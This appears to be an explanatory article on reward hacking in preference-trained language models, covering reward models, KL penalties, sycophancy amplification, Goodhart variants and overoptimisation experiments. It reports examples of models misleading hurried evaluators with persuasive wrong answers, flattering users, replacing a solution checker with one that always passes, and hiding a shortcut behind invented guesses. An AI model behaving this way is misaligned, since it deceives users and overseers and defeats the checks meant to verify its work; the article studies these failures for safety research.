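# Reward hacking in preference-trained language models and its safety consequences

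## How preference training works and where it can go wrong

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's score without improving the quality that the score stands for, or while making that quality worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recall an early example in which a program steering a boat in a video game collected points by circling and repeatedly hitting the same target. The problem matters for language models because developers train chat assistants partly on a score that estimates how much people will like an answer. People sometimes like false answers, and the estimate is sometimes wrong about what people like, so training can raise a model's score while making its answers worse.

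Preference training means training a language model on judgements of which answer is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The usual recipe comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

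### From a pretrained model to a reward model

Preference training starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, such a model may produce an answer or more questions, since both are plausible continuations of the text. The language model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, which here means a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

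Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This teaches the model to behave like an assistant, but good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is rarely one correct text to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

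The next step is to collect comparisons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

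A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The link between the numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

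Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the probability that a person chooses A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. In this example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

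Reward models predict people's choices about as well as people predict each other's, but they still get more than a quarter of them wrong. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test on separate groups of contractors, reward models predicted the choices of people whose comparisons they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of people whose comparisons they had not seen 69.6% of the time. The formula also uses one scale of quality for everyone, so the standard model treats disagreement between annotators as noise, even when they disagree because they know or want different things.

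### Reinforcement learning against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers no longer need a person to judge each answer. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues did this on about 31,000 prompts with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves the model's earlier language skills, training maximises

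$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ generates for prompts $x$. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model fine-tuned on examples. This divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the starting model.

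The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the fine-tuned model. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. At β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from that answer's score, which a modest gain in reward will offset. At β = 1 it subtracts 2.3, and few answers will gain enough reward to make up for that. A large β therefore keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model, while a β near zero lets it move wherever the score is highest. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a rising score still brings better answers. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it discourages a shift towards honest answers as much as an equally large shift towards bad ones.

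Preference training does improve models. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These improvements are one reason developers still use preference training despite reward hacking.

### Three quantities and two gaps

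Suppose someone asks a model a question about a story several thousand words long and offers two possible answers. The model picks the wrong one and defends it with a confident argument and a quotation that seems to settle the matter but means something else in context. A paid evaluator has three minutes to decide whether the answer is right, which is not enough time to read the story.

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities in such a case. The first is the true objective, which is what the developers want, here a correct answer. Careful experts without a time limit could establish it, but they cost too much to use throughout training. The second is the judgement of the hurried evaluator, who relies on shortcuts and tends to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The training algorithm uses only the third, which is the reward model's prediction of that judgement.

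The table sets the persuasive wrong answer beside two others. The scores are illustrative.

| Answer | True objective | Hurried evaluator | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a plain argument | Correct | Approves, with some doubt | 1 |
| Wrong, with a persuasive argument | Incorrect | Approves | 2 |
| Garbled text that happens to trigger a high score | Incorrect | Rejects at once | 3 |

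The garbled text exploits a gap between the reward model and the evaluator, here called the prediction gap. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from models that had been fine-tuned on examples but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, it produces answers unlike those, and the reward model's accuracy on the old answers is little guarantee of its accuracy on the new ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier work, in which reward models trained on the same data behaved very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the hacking that researchers have observed involves ordinary prose rather than gibberish, and exploits surface features that correlate with high scores.

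Answers that exploit only the prediction gap are often easy to spot. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model from 2017 whose reward was ROUGE, an automatic count of words shared with a reference summary. The model scored well, but its summaries were barely readable. They consider this kind of failure less harmful because people who recognise a bad output can reject it. That protection depends on somebody reading the output.

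The persuasive wrong answer exploits a different gap, the one between the evaluator's judgement and the truth, which we can call the judgement gap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model's scores of 2 and 1 predict that evaluators will choose the persuasive wrong answer over the plain right one 73% of the time, and this prediction may be quite accurate. Neither a better reward model nor a million more comparisons from evaluators with three minutes each would help. Training against such a score makes persuasive errors more common, and the evaluators who might have caught them are the same people whose approval set the score. In an experiment with human evaluators, Wen and colleagues found that this happens under ordinary RLHF.

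Contractors can reward something other than the developers' aim even when they take their time and follow their instructions perfectly. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about.

In professional work the two gaps can be hard to tell apart. *HARVE* (2026), which proposes a way to repair reward models, catalogues answers that exploit them. Many of its examples come from law, including citations of invented cases, Latin maxims that add nothing, and arguments that leave out part of a legal test. A lawyer given an hour would reject most of these answers, while a layperson might accept them all, so which gap an answer exploits depends partly on who is judging it.

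### Other sources of reward

Not all preference training uses a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It rests on the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, from which one can express an answer's reward through the policy's own probabilities. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, the reward is

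$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward model's score and adjusts the policy so that the formula predicts people's choices. In standard DPO, the policy writes no new answers during training and has no separate scoring network to exploit. The judgement gap remains, however, because the comparisons still come from the same people. If they chose the persuasive wrong answer, DPO raises its probability relative to the right one.

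Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. Liu and colleagues note that such rewards are less noisy than human preferences but cover only tasks with checkable results, and even for those tasks capture only a narrow part of what people want. A model can therefore pass the check without doing the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) points out that a reward for the final answer alone does not depend on whether the reasoning behind it is sound. In an example from the benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026), a model working on an arithmetic puzzle has access to the file that checks its solution and replaces the check with one that always passes.

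A third option is an AI grader, a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person. In Constitutional AI, a well-known version, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. An AI grader then chooses between pairs of new answers, and developers use its choices to train a reward model or the policy directly. This is far cheaper than human labelling, but it replaces the human evaluator's biases with the grader's, which may differ. An AI grader doesn't get tired, but it may be overconfident or favour certain phrasings.

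"Proxy reward" refers to any of these scores, whether it comes from a reward model, a test suite or a grader. Much of the recent evidence on reward hacking concerns tests and graders, and it may not apply to learned preferences.

Developers also train models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs or probabilities of a teacher model, often because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on the text, as it would on human demonstrations. The student can instead learn to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities score them, so the teacher plays much the same role as the reward model in RLHF. A student may have several teachers,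 or learn from an earlier version of itself. The teacher has often already been through preference training, and the student learns to imitate any habits the teacher acquired there.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that harm it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it similarly and lists among its forms long-windedness, made-up justifications and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. A bad answer alone is not enough to show reward hacking, because the behaviour must also raise the proxy reward.

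An ordinary error can occur without any reward encouraging it. For example, a model may give the wrong date for a battle because its pretraining text had the wrong date. If the model also invents a reference for that date because answers with references score better, the invented reference is reward hacking. Ordinary errors and reward hacking can look identical in the model's output. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the behaviour raises the score and whether it became more common during training.

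Overfitting is a failure to generalise from a sample to new cases of the same kind. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together. Developers can detect overfitting by testing the reward model on comparisons kept out of training, but this test can miss reward hacking. The policy may shift to kinds of answer that the held-out comparisons do not contain, or the held-out labels may come from evaluators with the same weaknesses as those who labelled the training data.

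*RH-Detect* counts deception as one form of reward hacking and defines it as strategic concealment, as when a model playing a word game reads the solution from a file and then invents plausible guesses to hide this. But the persuasive wrong answer about the story need not involve any such strategy. Training can make misleading arguments more frequent simply because evaluators approve them, whether or not the model represents the answer as false. Wen and colleagues call this kind of misleading "unintended" because the developers did not intend it, which leaves open what, if anything, the model intends. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, and a model's written reasoning is not always reliable. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* deals with cases in which that reasoning is a plausible fabrication that hides the shortcut the model took.

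## What theory predicts about optimising an imperfect reward

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which DPO relies on. This solution is the policy that training would reach if the learning algorithm worked perfectly, so studying it separates the effects of an imperfect reward from those of a particular training run.

### The policy that perfect training would reach

For a given prompt, take the probability of each possible answer under the starting model, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide all the results by the constant that makes them add up to 1:

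$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This operation is called exponential tilting. To see why it gives the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective, for any policy π, into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

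The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

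Suppose the starting model gives a flattering answer with probability 0.2 and an honest one with probability 0.8, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.5. At β = 0.25, the flattering answer's weight is 0.2 × e⁴ ≈ 10.9 and the honest answer's is 0.8 × e² ≈ 5.9, so the flattering answer's share rises to about 65%. Its share would be 97% at β = 0.1 and 29% at β = 1.

Tilting changes the odds between two answers by an amount that depends only on the gap in their rewards divided by β. Here the odds of flattery start at 1 to 4, and tilting multiplies them by exp(0.5/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.25 and 148 at β = 0.1. Under a weak penalty, a modest gap can therefore lead a model to give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time. The formula does not depend on why an answer scores well, so a high score earned by fooling evaluators has the same effect as one earned by being right.

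The formula also gives the rate at which any trait of the answers grows as developers weaken the penalty. Treat 1/β as the pressure that training applies. Differentiating the tilted policy with respect to it gives

$$\frac{d\,\pi(y)}{d(1/\beta)} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

An answer gains probability when its reward beats the policy's current average, and loses probability otherwise. Now let $g(y)$ measure some trait, such as length, or be 1 for flattering answers and 0 for the rest. Multiplying both sides by $g(y)$ and adding up over all answers gives

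$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(g, r)$$

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have higher rewards. In the two-answer example, it equals the flattering share times the honest share times the reward gap of 0.5. It is 0.08 at the start, 0.125 when the shares are equal, and about 0.01 once the flattering share reaches 97%. The flattering share therefore grows fastest when the two answers are equally likely.

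### How annotators' bias becomes sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this reasoning to sycophantic answers, which endorse a user's false belief. Sycophancy drew wide attention in 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering. While optimisation pressure is weak, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user.

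Under strong optimisation pressure, average scores can mislead because exp(reward/β) gives enormous weight to the highest scores. To adapt a counterexample from the paper, suppose a model starts out agreeing half the time. Every correcting answer scores 1. One in twenty agreeing answers scores 5, and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers average only 0.25, so a developer comparing averages would expect optimisation to make them less common. At β = 10 their share does fall, to 48%, but at β = 1 it rises to about 75%, almost all of it from the rare high scorers.

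Shapira and colleagues also conclude that amplification almost disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge and rarely agrees with false claims. This holds only under weak optimisation pressure. If a model initially agrees with a false claim once in a thousand times and the reward gap in favour of agreeing is 0.5, it will agree 96% of the time after optimisation at β = 0.05.

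If the Bradley–Terry formula fits annotators' choices and comparisons are unlimited, the reward gap between an agreeing and a correcting answer equals the logarithm of the odds that annotators choose the agreeing one. A mild bias in their choices can produce nearly uniform behaviour in the model. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, whichever two answers they see. Those are odds of 1.5, and tilting multiplies the policy's own odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 that is a factor of about 58, enough to take a model from agreeing with 20% of false beliefs to agreeing with 94%.

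However, a majority preference for agreement is not enough to produce this effect. Annotators might choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time in most pairs, but almost never in the 15% of pairs where agreement is outrageous. Agreeing answers can then win most comparisons overall and still have the lower average reward.

Annotators may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, this bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such labelling produces more sycophantic models than labelling by independent annotators, but they did not test this.

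The researchers took trivia and general-knowledge questions and added either a user's mistake ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Three open reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Some of that gap may reflect style, since the two sets of instructions could also have affected length or assertiveness, and the researchers did not control for either.

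They then tested the predicted direction with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so some of this match was nearly guaranteed. But the answers used to measure the gap came from a different model, so the direction carried over from one model's answers to another's. They also found more sycophancy in a model trained with PPO than in its starting model, though they compared only one such pair.

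Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement with false beliefs just enough to stop training from increasing it. In the flattery example, the penalty equals the gap of 0.5 and returns the flattering share to 20%. Among policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have reached. The penalty doesn't remove existing sycophancy, and it needs a detector that can tell during training whether an answer endorses a false belief. The detector is another proxy, and a policy may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways it misses. Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is the smallest sufficient one but did not train a model with it.

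### Almost every proxy is hackable

Removing one biased trait leaves others, which raises the question of whether any proxy is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its average under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

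$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the true objective, there may be a pair of policies, π and π′, for which switching from π to π′ raises $J_1$ but lowers $J_2$. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

In one of their examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

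Language models are stochastic policies, meaning they choose answers at random according to their probabilities, and the result for such policies is much stricter. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically.

A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still favour a worse policy. Suppose three answers have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a proxy scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both measures. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises the proxy score to 0.6 but lowers the true value to 0.5. To rule out every such switch, the proxy must place the middle answer exactly halfway between the other two, and it must score every other answer a model could write just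 as precisely. Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even among policies with near-optimal proxy reward, and among policies that are nearly deterministic.

The theorem covers both learned and hand-written rewards, but it does not show that hacking will be severe. In the example just given, the loss is 0.05. A reward counts as hackable if a harmful swap exists anywhere in the set, however small the harm and however unlikely training is to make that swap. The definition also covers policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which are usually harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. InstructGPT's reward model was almost certainly hackable in this sense, but contractors still preferred the trained model's answers.

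Skalse and colleagues recommend treating a learned reward as an aid to training in a controlled setting, and checking the resulting policy before release. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their standard for a safe proxy too restrictive. It argues that a useful definition of hacking should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. That seems right for judging whether a particular model has gone wrong. The theorem is useful for a different reason, which is that it rules out writing a simplified reward that is safe under unlimited optimisation.

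### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Whether true quality falls depends on the kind of error in the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, two of which are most relevant to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. An answer with a very high score probably has both high quality and a lucky error, so its quality is lower than its score suggests. For the simplest case, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula. Let the score be true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

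$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The developer gets half the improvement indicated by the score, but expected quality still rises with the score. This kind of noise makes optimisation less efficient but cannot by itself make answers worse.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a policy's outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data, where the learned relationship between reward and quality may no longer hold. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases in which longer answers are better. It learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional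 and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A developer can allow for noise by discounting high scores, but data from within the observed range give little sign that a relationship breaks down outside it. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to experiments in which true quality first rose and then fell, and they attribute most of the fall to extremal effects.

Three possible answers are enough to produce a fall of this kind. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a good answer has true quality 0.9, a mediocre one 0.6 and a hack 0.4. The reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature that the hack has a lot of, so the answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. The table applies the tilting formula to these numbers, with illustrative starting probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%.

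| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Hack | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.005 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Reward and quality correlate at 0.94 across the starting model's answers, so the reward would pass most tests. At first, training improves the model by replacing mediocre answers with good ones. Once the mediocre answers are gone, training can raise the reward only by shifting from the good answer to the hack. As β falls from 0.03 to 0.002, the reward rises by just 0.02, while quality falls by more than half.

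### When the KL penalty fails

In that example, a strong enough penalty would have prevented the damage. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some rewards a small KL divergence guarantees very little. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. If the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks at least exponentially as $t$ grows. If it is heavy-tailed, that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme errors are still rare but more likely.

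Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. A policy could leave 99% of its answers as they were and draw the other 1% from answers with errors above 1,000. Its average proxy reward would rise by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the original policy. If it instead drew one answer in 100,000 from those with errors above a million, it would gain at least as much with a divergence of about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, each of these changes would produce a divergence of about 10.

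Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can achieve any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to that model. Almost all its answers are the same as before, so average true quality hardly changes if true quality is light-tailed. They call this failure to improve despite a huge reward "catastrophic Goodhart", although the term does not imply that the model becomes harmful. Exponential tilting also fails in this case, because the constant $Z$ is infinite at every β and so no optimal policy exists. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal.

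Kwa and colleagues find the opposite when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. As β shrinks, true quality rises without limit, provided that it has no upper bound. This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose that errors occur only in answers of middling quality, are normally distributed and average zero, while the reward model scores excellent answers correctly. If the errors are large enough, almost all of the highest scores will belong to middling answers, and selecting for still higher scores will keep favouring them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence.

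Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models are heavy-tailed. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though results for random token strings were less clear. The team also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring for those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

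The theorem therefore probably does not explain the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is dependence between error and quality, meaning that features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They also note that their low-divergence policies are only one family of policies that earn high reward, and training may never reach them.

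This failure cannot occur when the reward has an upper limit, as with a test suite that returns only pass or fail. Such a reward can still be hacked in other ways, and the limit is a drawback where extreme outcomes matter. For example, if developers confined a stock-trading system's rewards to a fixed range, the system would have no incentive to consider how far a gain or loss went beyond that range.

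### The proxy compression hypothesis

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes a single explanation for reward hacking across preference models, AI graders and automatic tests, called the proxy compression hypothesis. People want many things from an answer, including truthfulness, the right tone and safety, and an evaluator compresses them into one score. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can therefore receive the same score. According to the survey, hacking results when strong optimisation pushes a policy into these blind spots and when the policy and evaluator adapt to each other in ways that preserve them.

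When compression gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same reward, tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and leaves the odds between them unchanged. Fabricated proofs therefore outnumber valid ones after training only if they did before. Suppose a model writes a valid proof 1% of the time, a fabricated one 20% of the time, and otherwise admits that it cannot solve the problem. Both proofs score 1 and the admission scores 0. At β = 0.2, fabricated proofs rise to 93% of answers and valid ones to about 5%, because tilting favours both kinds of proof equally over the admission. The survey similarly argues that policies move into blind spots because high rewards are easier to obtain there, and the tilting formula makes this argument precise.

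The survey also claims that hacking gets worse as models become more capable, but none of the results above implies this. A more capable model may find more hacks, but a larger share of its proofs may also be valid before optimisation begins. Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of overoptimisation in policies of two sizes. This evidence is limited, but it does not support the claim.

The hypothesis's main addition is mutual adaptation, because the theorems above all assume a fixed reward. In practice, developers often retrain a reward model on the policy's new answers. According to the survey, the two networks should settle on shared blind spots. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curves that repeated retraining should reduce overoptimisation, if each round behaves like the first. These predictions conflict, and the survey gives no conditions under which either would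 hold. It usefully classifies hacks by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts that imitate reasoning, weaknesses of the evaluator, or the tests and tools around it. Its explanation organises findings but includes no theorem or prediction of how large the effects would be.

### What theory leaves to measurement

For a fixed reward and starting model, theory predicts that a trait will increase if it covaries with the reward and decrease if it does not. Theory also identifies the conditions under which more optimisation stops helping: rare answers with undeserved high scores, errors that depend on quality, and heavy tails.

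The size of the effect is harder to predict, because the exponential magnifies small errors in the measured reward. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in measuring a reward gap changes the predicted odds by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 0.5 changes them by a factor of 148. Real training also stops well short of the optimum or misses it, because PPO runs with limited compute on a network that cannot represent every policy. The answers that matter most under strong optimisation pressure may be ones the starting model writes once in a million attempts, so an ordinary sample of its outputs will not contain them.

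Theory also does not predict which traits will grow. The covariance formula applies equally to flattery, length, invented references and honesty, and which of them a particular reward model favours depends on what its annotators preferred and what the network learned from them. None of these formulas predicts whether a trait that grows on one kind of task will then appear on others, because that depends on how networks generalise.

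## Experiments that compare the learned reward with a gold standard

Researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly to find the point at which training stops improving answers, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. Their experiments, and the later ones that build on them, study rewards learned from comparisons rather than rewards given by automatic tests.

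### A reward model in place of people

The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they kept for testing.
2. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. These were the proxies.
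3. They optimised a policy against one of the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling.
4. The gold model scored the optimised policy's answers.

A proxy has to learn the gold model's preferences from limited data, as an ordinary reward model has to learn people's. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

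### The rise and fall of the gold score

As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and fitted one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

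In both formulas, α governs the early gains and β the later losses. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty, and each method has its own α and β. The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which happens at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gold score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence for best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold score returns to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Halving β would double both the peak score and the value of d at which it occurs.

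Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the formula still held. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which is a problem for developers because they can see only the proxy score outside an experiment.

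Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold score, so a given divergence represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning had a higher peak gold score.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but not its gold score, so the penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

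### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as size increased. The early gains were therefore similar across sizes but lasted longer with larger proxies.

More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

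Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curves change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and gives no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, which beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log 2M). Separately, a policy limited to a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so the divergence developers allow should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

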